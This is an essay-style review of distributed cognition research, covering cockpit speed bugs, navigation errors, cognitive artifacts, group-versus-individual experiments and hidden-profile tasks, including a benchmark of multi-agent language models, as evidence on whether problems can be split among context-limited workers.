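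### Speeds in an airline cockpit

Airline crews also have to get numbers to the right person at the right moment. A jet's wings are shaped for fast flight and lose lift at low speed, so as the plane slows to land, the pilots extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and back edges of the wings. Each setting has its own minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins follows these speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet.

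The work begins about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still has time. The pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet to the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. It also lists a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The same pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of the airspeed dial. Later they compare the two dials with each other and with the card.

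During the descent, the flying pilot watches the airspeed needle fall towards a bug, a marker on the dial, and calls for the next flap setting. The other pilot checks that the speed is right for that setting and moves the lever. At 500 feet, the other pilot calls out the height, how far the speed is from its target, and how fast the plane is descending. The flying pilot, whose eyes are busy, can take this in by ear.

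Hutchins argues that speed bugs do nothing to improve a pilot's memory, though people usually call them memory aids. Instead of remembering a number and reading a scale, the pilot judges whether a needle is close to a marker. Pilots also use one bug in a way its designers never intended. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. Controlled experiments on external representations examine how much such changes in the form of a task can affect performance.

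The bugs also let a pilot do the thinking in a quiet period and use the result in a busy one, possibly after several interruptions. A tree of short-lived workers has to do something similar. The method works in the cockpit because each bug stays where the pilot put it and both pilots have learned what it means.

All the markers and callouts depend on one weight. If a pilot opens the booklet at the wrong card, both dials will show the same wrong speeds, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. But each card is labeled with its weight and normally sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can see whether the two weights match. The messages in the tram example had no such label.

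Hutchins had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit and had never seen a crew fail to work out and set the approach speeds. But he based his account mainly on an airline's operating manual, to spare readers the technical detail of real flights. The account explains how the arrangement is supposed to work and why it should be reliable, but contains little about how often the checks fail.

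Hutchins and Tove Klausen followed one crew through a recording of a simulated flight. They traced a clearance to climb from the controller's voice on the radio, through the crew's replies, to the device that warns pilots when they approach or leave a chosen altitude. Everyone in the cockpit could hear the radio, so the others could check what one member did with the message. The pilots also needed only very brief remarks, because each could count on the others to know the procedures. Researchers who study shared mental models try to measure that kind of common understanding.

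### When the checks share a source

Later work on automated bridges and cockpits makes the early studies look less reassuring. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* (1999), Hutchins observes that modern flight decks are easy to use when everything goes right, but that automation creates new kinds of problems when something goes wrong.

In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, many miles from its intended track. Its satellite navigation receiver had lost its antenna signal and switched to estimating the position from course and speed. The officers plotted the receiver's positions on the chart and the autopilot steered by them, so the chart and the autopilot agreed. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, quote the official finding that the officers missed numerous opportunities to detect the drift. They object that accident reports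 of this kind tend to explain accidents by individuals' motivation, although tools shape what people notice.

Officers on the *Royal Majesty* saw far more of the whole than a bearing taker does, and they had other ways to find their position. They still missed the error because they relied on comparing two copies of one estimate. On the *Palau*, each line came from a separate sighting of a separate landmark. The three bearings shared a compass, but a compass error usually showed in the geometry of the lines too. Someone reading ten safety papers that share a hidden assumption is in much the same position as the officers, and letting one person see everything would not by itself solve the problem.

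### Whether the team itself thinks

Hutchins treats the team and its tools as one cognitive system, and his readers disagreed about what this view adds. In the symposium with Keller and Bazerman, the sociologist Bruno Latour took the book to show that cognition has nothing to do with individual minds. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admired the description of the crew but thought the description would be just as convincing without the cognitive vocabulary.

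Philosophers have since argued over whether groups can literally think. Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone defended the idea in *Recognizing Group Cognition* (2010), and Ludwig sets out their case and attacks it in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* Their case relies on the parity principle that a group performs a cognitive process when it carries out a process we would call cognitive in one person's head.

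One of their examples is the network of paths that people wear into university lawns. Walkers prefer routes that are short and already visible, and in the right conditions their choices produce a network close to the shortest one that connects all the buildings. Finding the shortest network is a hard mathematical problem, and the walkers don't know they are solving it. Another example is an experiment with 106 people in 18 groups. In each round, each member of a group entered a number, trying to make the group's total match a secret target, and the group then learned whether the total was too high or too low. Over time, some players came to make large adjustments while others kept their numbers fairly steady, and groups in which these roles were more distinct improved more. Nobody had assigned the roles, so the result resembles what happened on the ship after the gyrocompass failed.

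Ludwig replies that the walkers aren't solving a problem, because solving a problem requires aiming to solve it. Someone who stumbles on a treasure chest during a walk hasn't solved the problem of paying off a mortgage. The players in the number game do share a goal, but Ludwig thinks this requires only several people who each contribute to one outcome. When a group lifts a piano, each member is an agent of a single event, the piano going up. If one person had lifted it, that person would have been the agent, but it doesn't follow that the group is an agent in addition to its members. Ludwig argues that it doesn't follow for thinking either. He accepts that a group mind is possible in principle, but says these examples give no reason to believe in one.

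Ludwig's argument seems stronger here, since the parity principle assumes much of what it is supposed to prove. But the case for decomposition doesn't depend on who is right, because the factored cognition hypothesis is about how good the answers are. The position plotted on the chart is equally accurate whether the group thinks or only the sailors do. Even if groups do think, they may think worse than one well-informed person, and in the number game smaller groups did better than larger ones.

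Ludwig's view implies that the context-limited worker who priced the buses did not join in solving the town's problem, because that worker had never heard of the tram, just as the walkers did not join in designing a network of paths. The credit would go to whoever set up the tree. This could matter for deciding who is responsible for the advice, but it would not have kept the town from buying the wrong vehicles.

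## Experiments on tools and external representations

To measure how much a tool changes a task, experimenters give people one problem in several forms and compare the results.

A cognitive artifact is a made object, such as a chart or checklist, that stores, displays or transforms information for its user. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argues in *The Power of Representation*, as Hutchins does in his account of speed bugs, that such objects change the task instead of simply adding memory. Norman describes a game in which two players take turns claiming digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If A has 8, 4 and 5, B has 2 and 3, and it is B's turn, B has to work through the sums to find that only 6 will stop A from winning.

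The digits can also be arranged in a square, with 4 9 2 in the top row, 3 5 7 in the middle and 8 1 6 at the bottom. Every three digits that add up to 15 then lie on a straight line, so the game becomes noughts and crosses. B can see at a glance, without doing any arithmetic, that A is about to complete the diagonal from 4 to 6. Norman notes that the version with sums is easier for a computer. So a sub-task that is too hard for a context-limited worker in one form may be easy in another.

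### Same information, different amounts of work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in one can be inferred from the other, and vice versa. They are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is just as quick and easy from the other.

One of their examples is a system of three pulleys, several ropes and two weights in balance. The solver has to find the ratio of the weights. If the first weight is 1, the rope holding it carries 1 on both sides of the pulley, so the rope that supports the pulley carries 2. Four more steps of this kind show that the second weight is 5.

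Larkin and Simon compared two ways of giving a program the facts. When the facts were a list of statements that the program searched in order, it had to examine 138 items over the seven steps. When the program could look up facts by their place in a diagram, it hardly had to search, because each step needed only facts next to the ones it had just used. The figure of 138 depends on their assumptions about how attention moves down a list, and they did not time people on the problem. They also point out that diagrams are useful only to people who know how to reason from them, which may be why some physics students refuse to draw them.

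In a tree of sub-questions, the worker who combines the answers usually gets a list of sentences. Forty correct sentences might contain everything needed for the right conclusion and still take the worker more than fifteen minutes to combine.

### Oranges, doughnuts and coffee cups

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested people on versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving objects of different sizes between three places. The player pretends to be a waiter with one free hand and must follow three rules:

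1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object at a place.

The rules were the same in every version of the main experiment, but the materials enforced some of them. Eighteen students each played all three versions. Before starting, they had to recite twice, without a mistake, the rules they were given.

| Version | Rules to memorise | Rules the objects enforce | Games in which the smallest object reached its final place before the medium one |
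|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 1, 2, 3 | None | 11 of 18 |
| Doughnuts (plastic rings) on poles | 1, 2 | 3 | 10 of 18 |
| Full cups of coffee, stacked | 1 | 2, 3 | 16 of 18 |

Suppose all three objects start in front of the middle customer and must end with the large one on the left, the medium one in the middle and the small one on the right. The shortest solution takes seven moves: large to the right, medium to the left, large to the left, small to the right, large to the right, medium to the middle, large to the left.

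After the first move, a player may want to send the small object straight to the right, where it belongs. With oranges, nothing physically prevents this, so the player has to remember that the move breaks rule 3, because the medium orange is on the same plate, and rule 2, because the large orange is already on the right. With doughnuts, the medium ring sits on top of the small one, so the player can't take the small one off the pole. The rings therefore enforce rule 3, but the player still has to remember rule 2. With coffee, the medium cup stands on the small one, and placing a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so the player has to remember only rule 1.

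Zhang and Norman found that the oranges version was the hardest and the coffee version the easiest, with statistically significant differences between the two in time, moves and errors. The doughnuts version came in between. Players made significantly fewer errors with doughnuts than with oranges, but the differences in time and moves were less certain, and none of the differences between doughnuts and coffee was significant. Every error broke a rule that the player had memorised rather than one that the objects enforced, although few players could state the enforced rules when asked afterwards.

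This is encouraging for factored cognition because it shows that people can follow a rule they couldn't explain. The coffee rule depends on some shared background, though, since players had to know that waiters shouldn't spill drinks.

The coffee may also have helped players plan. Once the small object is in its final place, only three more moves are needed, and the stacked cups suggested putting the small one there first. Zhang and Norman think players also had more capacity for planning because they had fewer rules to check mentally.

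Two further experiments, with 24 students each, varied the number of rules from one to four. The fourth rule kept the largest and smallest objects apart unless the medium one was with them. When players had to memorise every rule, the three-rule puzzle was the hardest, though not significantly harder than the four-rule one. When the objects enforced all but the first rule, nobody made an error, but the puzzles still tended to get harder as Zhang and Norman added rules. Players still had to work out which legal moves led to a solution.

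In the last experiment, 36 students memorised all three rules and played versions in which size, colour or location carried the information. They were generally faster and made fewer errors when location carried it. Colours have no natural order, so players who used them to rank the objects had to remember the ranking, but they did not do significantly worse than players who could see the ranking in the objects' sizes. Putting information into the world therefore does not always help much, and the form the information takes can matter more.

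### Turning a piece to find out where it fits

Players of the video game Tetris rotate, shift and drop falling shapes to fit them into gaps at the bottom of the screen. Kirsh and Maglio (1994) noticed in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* that players rotate shapes more than they need to. The paper distinguishes pragmatic actions, which bring a player physically closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which make the player's thinking easier, faster or more reliable.

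Tetris players can rotate a shape 90 degrees with a key in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that imagining the same rotation takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, though they tested only three players. So it can be quicker to rotate the shape and look. Players also rotated shapes that had only partly entered the screen, which revealed the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds early. They did this more often when the visible part and its column weren't enough to identify the shape. Before about 1% of drops, players moved the shape to the wall and back, apparently to count columns, mainly when it had a long way to fall.

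Maglio and Kirsh's *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* later reported that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) disagree in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*. They recorded 173 games by 59 players, most of them at two tournaments, and counted possible epistemic actions under five definitions. Under the loosest definitions, these actions became more common as skill rose among weaker players, then declined among stronger ones. The best players rarely used them under any definition. Counting these actions is difficult because an extra move can also be a slip or a change of mind. But this sample covers a much wider range of skill, so its result seems more reliable.

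The version of Tetris that Destefano and colleagues used showed each shape whole from the start, so players had no reason to rotate early. They argue that even when part of a shape is hidden, early rotation isn't a substitute for thinking, because thinking can't reveal the hidden squares. That makes early rotation the more relevant case for decomposition. A worker who is missing a fact may need some way to act on the problem and see what happens, as the plotter on the *Palau* did when he moved the hoey, and a written sub-question alone doesn't provide one.

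### What people forget once they have written it down

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as setting a reminder. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had students copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. The students could see only the original or their copy at any one time, but could switch as often as they liked. In the first experiment, half of the 172 students had to wait two seconds for each look at the original. These students relied more on memory and did worse at the copying than the others, but remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test.

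In a later experiment, students who had to offload as much as possible almost completely avoided the memory loss if they knew about the test in advance. Offloading therefore doesn't prevent learning, but people who trust the external copy tend not to try to learn the material.

Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, asked whether people also forget how the things they save are related. Participants typed out 48 words from eight categories, such as types of food. Half of them knew that they would not have the list later. The other half expected to have it but did not get it, and they remembered less about both the words and the categories. Lu and colleagues had earlier found that memory for such relations survived, but they used shorter lists on a single theme. Magen and Tomer-Offen recommend organising external stores so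 that relations stand out.

Offloading does not always weaken memory. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, people with reminders or scheduled emails were better than people without them at getting an email sent on time, and remembered just as much afterwards. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, describe reminders as highly effective but note systematic biases in how people choose to use them. According to *Get the unbalance right*, people tend to offload more than they need to and to keep offloading once they have started.

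A worker who stops after fifteen minutes has little use for long-term memory. Lacking it is probably a bigger problem for whoever combines the answers, because they need to know how two answers relate to notice that they don't fit together. Someone who files each answer as it arrives may never think about how the answers relate.

### A shared chart is also context

In the tram example, the worker at the top could have posted a chart with thirty columns, one for each year, and asked each of the others to fill in a row. The worker pricing the buses would have had to decide what to enter for year 16, and would probably have remembered that buses last fifteen years. The total would then have included the missing 35 million. That worker wouldn't have needed to remember anything for long or to know about the tram.

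But the chart works because it reveals the thirty-year period, which the original sub-question left out. A shared record makes up for a worker's poor memory by letting the worker see more, so it relaxes the limit that the factored cognition hypothesis depends on. In the puzzle and Tetris experiments, one person acted on the whole problem with nearly everything in view. With the coffee cups, a player who could see only one plate would not know whether another cup was waiting at the destination. These experiments are good evidence that people can manage with little memory, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people can manage when they see only a small part of the problem.

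Whoever designs the record also needs to know what its readers will ask. Norman describes a stroke patient whose prescription listed six drugs, each with its own timing. The list suited the doctor, who thinks drug by drug, but the patient had to read all six lines to find out what to take at lunch. The psychologist Ruth Day rearranged the list as a table with drugs down the side and times of day across the top, and people interpreted the table more accurately than the list.

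Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, report that when manufacturers replaced round airspeed dials with digital strips, they removed features that pilots used to judge speed without reading a number. One later airliner returned to the old design, showing a copy of the dial on a screen. Hollan and colleagues blame the designers for not studying how pilots used the original dials.

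The worker at the top of a tree has to design the record before knowing which facts will matter. Sometimes a standard form is enough. A year-by-year table, for example, might suit almost any comparison of long-term costs. For an unfamiliar question, choosing the right columns may take most of the effort. Norman also warns that people tend to forget or underweight whatever a representation leaves out, so an omission from a shared chart could mislead everyone who uses it.

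Another difficulty with a common record is that one worker's wrong entry can spread to all the others. Kirsh and Maglio point out that Tetris players can rely on the rotate key because nobody else can change its effect. Workers who share a record don't have that assurance. They may also see which answer would favour a particular conclusion, which researchers hoped to prevent by isolating sub-questions. Giving each worker only one blank row would preserve some of that protection. The worker pricing the buses would learn that the period was thirty years, but not that the alternative was a tram.

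## Experiments comparing groups with individuals

The puzzle and Tetris experiments tested one person at a time. Psychologists have also given whole problems to groups who can talk freely, and compared them with the same number of people working alone. In two well-known results, groups beat the best individuals at cracking a code, but came up with about half as many ideas as people brainstorming separately, or even fewer.

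### Cracking a code together

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and three colleagues tested individuals and groups of two to five people. According to the magazine The Psychologist, 760 students took part. The letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in random order, and the solvers had to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, made a guess about the code and learned whether it was right.

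Suppose someone asks for A + B and the answer is DG. Two different digits add up to at most 17, so D must be 1. Asking for the sum of all ten letters is cleverer. The digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the two letters in the answer must stand for 4 and 5. Anyone who thinks of this can explain it in a sentence, and the others can check it even if they would never have thought of it.

Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. The three group sizes did equally well. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups and, as Scientific American reported, did no better than two people working separately. ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems* reports that Laughlin attributed the groups' success to their ability to adopt correct answers, reject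 wrong ones and process information effectively.

Simple arithmetic shows why it is hard for a group to beat its best member. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of solving a problem alone. At least one of four people will then solve it 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% of the time. If the group accepts the right answer whenever one member proposes it, a rule psychologists call "truth wins", it also succeeds 87% of the time and so only matches its best member. If it accepts the answer only when at least two members have found it ("truth-supported wins"), it succeeds about 52% of the time. *Group Problem Solving*, a University of Oregon lecture outline, links "truth wins" to insight problems and "truth-supported wins" to most other problems with correct answers.

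To do better than 87%, members have to build on each other's partial ideas or correct each other's mistakes. In letters-to-numbers problems, they can do this on every trial, because one member can reason from what another has deduced.

Groups did less well when they had to infer a general rule from examples. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working alone. The groups matched only the second-best individual at finding correct hypotheses, though they matched the best at rejecting implausible ones. A likely reason is that one counterexample can disprove a rule, while a rule can fit many examples and still be wrong.

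### Waiting for a turn to speak

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, wrote in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared real groups with nominal groups, meaning the same number of people working alone with their ideas pooled. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. The other four, all with pairs, found no difference.

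In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe gave 48 school pupils 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. When pupils expected the researchers to assess them individually, groups of four produced 32 different ideas on average, while four pupils working alone produced 84 between them. The ideas were of about the same average quality, so the pupils working alone also had more good ideas, 13 compared with 3.

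One possible explanation was free riding, since people may make less effort if nobody will know who contributed what. Pupils produced more when they expected to be assessed individually, but most of the gap between groups and individuals remained. Another possible explanation was fear of judgement. Students working alone suggested about 63 ways to improve life in the suburbs when nobody was judging them, and 31 when they believed judges were listening behind a one-way mirror. But in a further experiment, adding judges and a camera did not significantly narrow the gap.

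The remaining explanation was production blocking, which means that members have to wait while someone else speaks. Diehl and Stroebe tested it with 60 students and a set of lights that showed who was talking:

| How the four students worked | Different ideas per four students |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| In separate rooms, hearing each other, speaking only when nobody else was | 38 |
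| In separate rooms, not hearing each other, speaking only when nobody else was | 46 |
| In separate rooms, with lights they could ignore | 103 |
| In separate rooms, without lights | 106 |

Each arrangement had only three sets of four students, but the difference between those who had to wait and those who didn't was large and statistically significant. Even students who heard nothing from the others produced less than half as many ideas if they had to wait for a light to go out, so the content of other people's remarks can't explain the loss. A lack of time can't explain it either, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that waiting interferes with the thinking that generates ideas.

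These results support splitting up at least one kind of thinking. Workers who write their answers separately never have to wait for each other to finish speaking, so they should be good at producing a wide range of possibilities. Workers may also try harder when each has a separate piece of the task. Diehl and Stroebe describe an earlier experiment by Harkins and Petty in which people who listed uses for an object produced more when they believed each group member had a different object.

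But combining the results was unusually easy in the brainstorming experiments, because assistants only had to remove duplicates. Nobody had to decide which of the 84 ideas a government should try.

### How the task and the baseline affect the verdict

Ivan Steiner, who introduced the idea of process loss, also classified the tasks that groups do. He asked whether a task is divisible, so that members can usefully work on separate parts, or unitary. He also asked whether the aim is to do as much as possible (maximising) or to achieve a precise result (optimising). His best-known distinction concerns how members' contributions combine:

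| Task type | What determines the group's result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of the contributions | Pulling weights together |
| Disjunctive | The best contribution | A problem with one solution |
| Conjunctive | The worst contribution | Climbing roped together |
| Discretionary | Whatever weights the members choose | Agreeing on an estimate |

A task's type can depend on its goal. Brainstorming is additive if the goal is a long list of ideas and disjunctive if one good idea is enough.

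The choice of baseline matters just as much. *The Task Space* reports an experiment in which one task was to think of ways to categorize foods. Groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, which counts as strong group advantage. But three people who each worked at the best individual's rate and never repeated one another would produce three times as many ideas as that individual. Brainstorming researchers compare a group with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone, so they might have recorded a loss for the same groups. The two results would not conflict, because a manager would use the first comparison to judge whether a group will produce more than the best single person, and the second to judge whether people who are already available should talk to each other.

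Neither baseline gives one person the combined working time of the whole group. Four students brainstorming for 15 minutes work a combined hour, but Diehl and Stroebe did not test what one student could do in an hour. That comparison would be more relevant to factored cognition.

### Assigning students to rooms

Groups might be more useful on complicated problems, where there is more work to share, but their members might also get in each other's way more. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, using a task they could make harder without changing its nature.

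Participants assign imaginary students to rooms. Each student is worth a different number of points in each room, and participants try to get the highest total without breaking rules such as "A and J may not share a room or be neighbours". An easy version has six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. Ignoring the rules, the easy version has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible arrangements and the hard one has 8¹⁸, or about 18 quadrillion. The researchers ranked the versions by how long a computer program took to find the best arrangement.

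The researchers first measured the skill of 1,200 people by having them do five of these tasks alone. Then 828 of them did a second round, either alone or in groups of three. Group members could see the whole problem, chat by text and move different students at the same time. The researchers compared these groups with nominal groups, which were sets of three people who had worked alone. From each nominal group they took a random member and the members with the highest score, the fastest time and the best efficiency (score divided by time) in the first round. These comparisons resemble the choice a manager makes when picking someone based on past performance.

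Groups scored higher than a randomly chosen member but slightly lower than the member with the best past score, and the latter difference was only just statistically significant. On simple tasks they were less efficient than the individuals with the best records. On the most complex tasks they were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one.

Most of this advantage came from speed. Between the easiest and hardest tasks, average scores fell only from about 95% to 85% of the maximum, while the average time tripled from two minutes to six. The researchers measured elapsed time rather than total labour. Three people who finish as quickly as one have used three times as much labour, so the result is more useful to someone who needs the work done quickly than to someone paying for each hour of labour.

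Almaatouq and colleagues used the software's record of every move to time each stage of the work. Groups found a first solution sooner than individuals at every level of complexity, and on the hardest tasks they also reached their best solution sooner. But they spent longer trying other arrangements after finding their best one, and longer deciding to submit. These delays were about as long on easy tasks as on hard ones, so groups saved enough time to make up for them only on the hard tasks. The members may have saved time by dividing the work, but they may also have settled more readily for a solution that was good enough. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

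A smaller study of the same task seems to contradict these results. In *Better together*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave easy or hard versions to 85 people, mostly students, who worked alone or in groups of three on video calls. On the easy versions, groups scored 100% and individuals 94%, a significant difference. On the hard versions, groups scored 90% and individuals 94%, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.052).

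The two studies agree more about easy tasks than they appear to. In the 2021 experiment, groups also scored higher than a random individual at every level. Their disadvantage on simple tasks was that they took longer, and Nederhand and colleagues did not measure time.

The findings on hard tasks conflict somewhat, but the newer evidence is weak. The analysis treats the 21 people in each group condition as separate results, although they formed only seven groups, each of which gave one joint answer. The hard version, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, was also much easier than the hardest one in 2021. Nederhand and colleagues suggest that some members may have sat back while the person sharing the screen did the work. Having to do everything through that one screen may also have hindered the groups, much as brainstorming groups are hindered because only one member can speak at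 a time. Group members reported about as much mental effort as people working alone.

### Twenty tasks instead of one

An experiment on one task can't show whether complexity generally favours groups. The experiment in *The Task Space* was designed for that kind of question. The researchers collected 102 tasks from earlier studies and had 121 online workers rate them on nearly all of 24 features, such as whether a task has one best solution. They then tested people on 20 of the tasks.

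Groups usually beat a random member but only sometimes the best one. Depending on the task, they did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. They had a strong overall advantage in only five of the 20 tasks.

Task complexity had no consistent effect on the groups' advantage over a random member. The advantage grew with complexity in the room-assignment task, as it had in 2021, but shrank in Whac-a-Mole, where players hit targets as they pop up. Researchers who studied only one of these tasks could have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about groups in general.

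The researchers then trained a statistical model on 15 of the tasks and used it to predict the results on the other five. It did better than a model that used a traditional classification of tasks, which was no better than ignoring the task altogether. To see which features mattered most, they scrambled the values of each in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. Demonstrable correctness mattered most, accounting for about 20% of the model's error for strong group advantage and 15% for weak. The need for creative thinking came second, at just over 10%. The third feature, at only about 5%, was whether people could usefully divide the task into parts (which helped groups) for strong advantage, and uncertainty about whether a solution would work (which hurt them) for weak.

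This pattern may explain why groups did so much better at constructing words than at writing advertisements. Anyone can check whether a string of letters is an English word, but members can argue at length about whether a slogan is appealing. Groups also did very well at unscrambling anagrams and badly at a moral dilemma.

This suggests, but doesn't show, that demonstrable correctness caused the advantage. The researchers assigned people to tasks at random, but they did not change one feature of a task while keeping the others fixed. Constructing words and writing advertisements differ in many ways besides how easy it is to check the result. The ranking may also exaggerate the gap between demonstrable correctness and divisibility, because the measure of the first combined seven ratings and the measure of the second used only one. The test also covered only five tasks. Still, the result fits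 Laughlin's experiments. It also fits a review of 21 studies by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which found collective intelligence only on well-structured tasks (cited in *The Task Space*). Other researchers look for a general intelligence of groups, which would make some groups better than others across many kinds of task.

### Recognising a right answer

Demonstrable correctness is the degree to which people can recognise a right answer as right once someone proposes it. Laughlin and his colleague Alan Ellis set out conditions for it in 1986, which *The Task Space* turned into questions for its raters. They include:

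- Does the problem contain enough information to find a valid solution?
- Could a participant with enough ability, time and motivation find a solution that is provably correct?
- If someone who can solve the problem explains the answer, will others accept it as correct without argument?

The last question is partly about the group's members and what they communicate to each other. A proof will not convince members who lack the background to follow it or never see it. Members may also have reasons to prefer another answer. Nate Meikle, a business researcher quoted in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), points out that people may care more about pleasing their boss than about being right.

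The records of the room-assignment task suggest that choosing between solutions held groups back more than finding them. Groups tried more arrangements than any of the selected individuals, tried them faster and explored a wider range, but the best arrangement they found was no better than the top-scoring individual's best. They also failed to submit their own best arrangement about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for that individual. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving the best solution so far, so that a group can go back to it. A program that runs a tree of workers could easily do this if it had a way to score each solution.

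Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, had people classify photographs of wildlife in Mozambique, alone or in pairs, without telling them whether they were right. Some had practised on antelopes, which are hard to tell apart, and others on a broader mix of animals. Pairs worked more slowly than individuals with the same training. People with only general training identified species more accurately when paired with an antelope specialist. But specialists working alone improved their accuracy by 40% over their starting level, while pairs of specialists improved by 24%, so adding a second specialist did not help. It would have been better to let the specialists work alone, but whoever assigned the work would first have needed to know who they were. Teams of language models face the same difficulty in making use of their best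 member.

How a question is divided into a tree of sub-questions affects how easily anyone can recognise a right answer. Someone who knows nothing about buses will find it hard to judge the answer "The bus line costs 8 million a year to run". If the answer lists drivers' pay, fuel and repairs, they can at least check the addition and ask what is missing. Splitting a problem into steps can therefore make errors easier to find, as supporters of factored cognition hope, but only if the person combining the answers receives enough of each step to judge it.

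These experiments give anyone designing such a tree a reason to spend at least as much effort on checking and joining answers as on dividing the question. They can't show that dividing is easy, because the groups could usually see the whole problem and change who did what as they worked. Workers who see only their own piece can't make those changes, so a bad division would probably do far more harm. In hidden-profile experiments, researchers withhold some of the information from each group member.

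## Experiments on information that only one member holds

A hidden profile is a decision task in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and only the pooled private facts reveal the right one. A researcher can also give all the facts to one person, and comparing the results shows how much a group loses when each member holds a different part of the evidence.

### Four facts about an evacuation

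*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for AI models. In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate during heavy rain. They all know the same seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies. A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, but a mudslide has blocked the trails. People could sleep in a school there, with little privacy. North Hill looks like the worst choice based on these facts.

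Each leader also knows one thing that the others don't:

| Leader | Private fact |
|---|---|
| First | The river is just below the bridge |
| Second | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Third | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Fourth | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out West City, and the last two rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. But no leader can work this out alone. The fourth leader doesn't know where the truck is, so the fire seems irrelevant to the choice. As with the two connectors, the value of one fact depends on another that someone else holds. A leader who tries to report only what matters may therefore leave out what the group needs, like the worker in the tram example who knew how long a bus lasts.

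### From one experiment to 65

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of that candidate's good points, though the group together had them all. Only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate.

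The students could have fixed the problem by telling each other what they had read. But *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) reports that groups spent more time on what everyone already knew, and that discussion often strengthened the preferences members started with.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups with full information. They also compared two measures of discussion, coverage (the share of the group's private facts that it mentions) and focus (the share of the discussion that concerns private facts). A group that mentions two of its eight private facts and nothing else has 100% focus but 25% coverage.

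Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* that coverage correlated 0.56 with decision quality, and focus only 0.25. Coverage thus accounted for about 31% of the variance in decision quality, and focus for about 6%. The correlation doesn't prove that sharing more facts caused the better decisions, because more capable or more motivated groups may both share more and decide better.

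### Why the facts stay private

Groups may mention shared facts more often than private ones simply because more members can bring them up, even if no one is biased toward shared facts. Suppose each member independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A private fact then comes up 30% of the time, but a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The chance that all four private facts in the evacuation task come up is less than 1%.

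A second explanation is that facts gain credibility when several people state them. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, isolated this effect in language models. They gave a model notes containing every fact, each tagged with the agents who had stated it. In tasks where the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, removing the tags raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 73% to 97%. The researchers had given the shared facts to every agent, so several agents stating a fact was no more evidence for it than one agent stating it.

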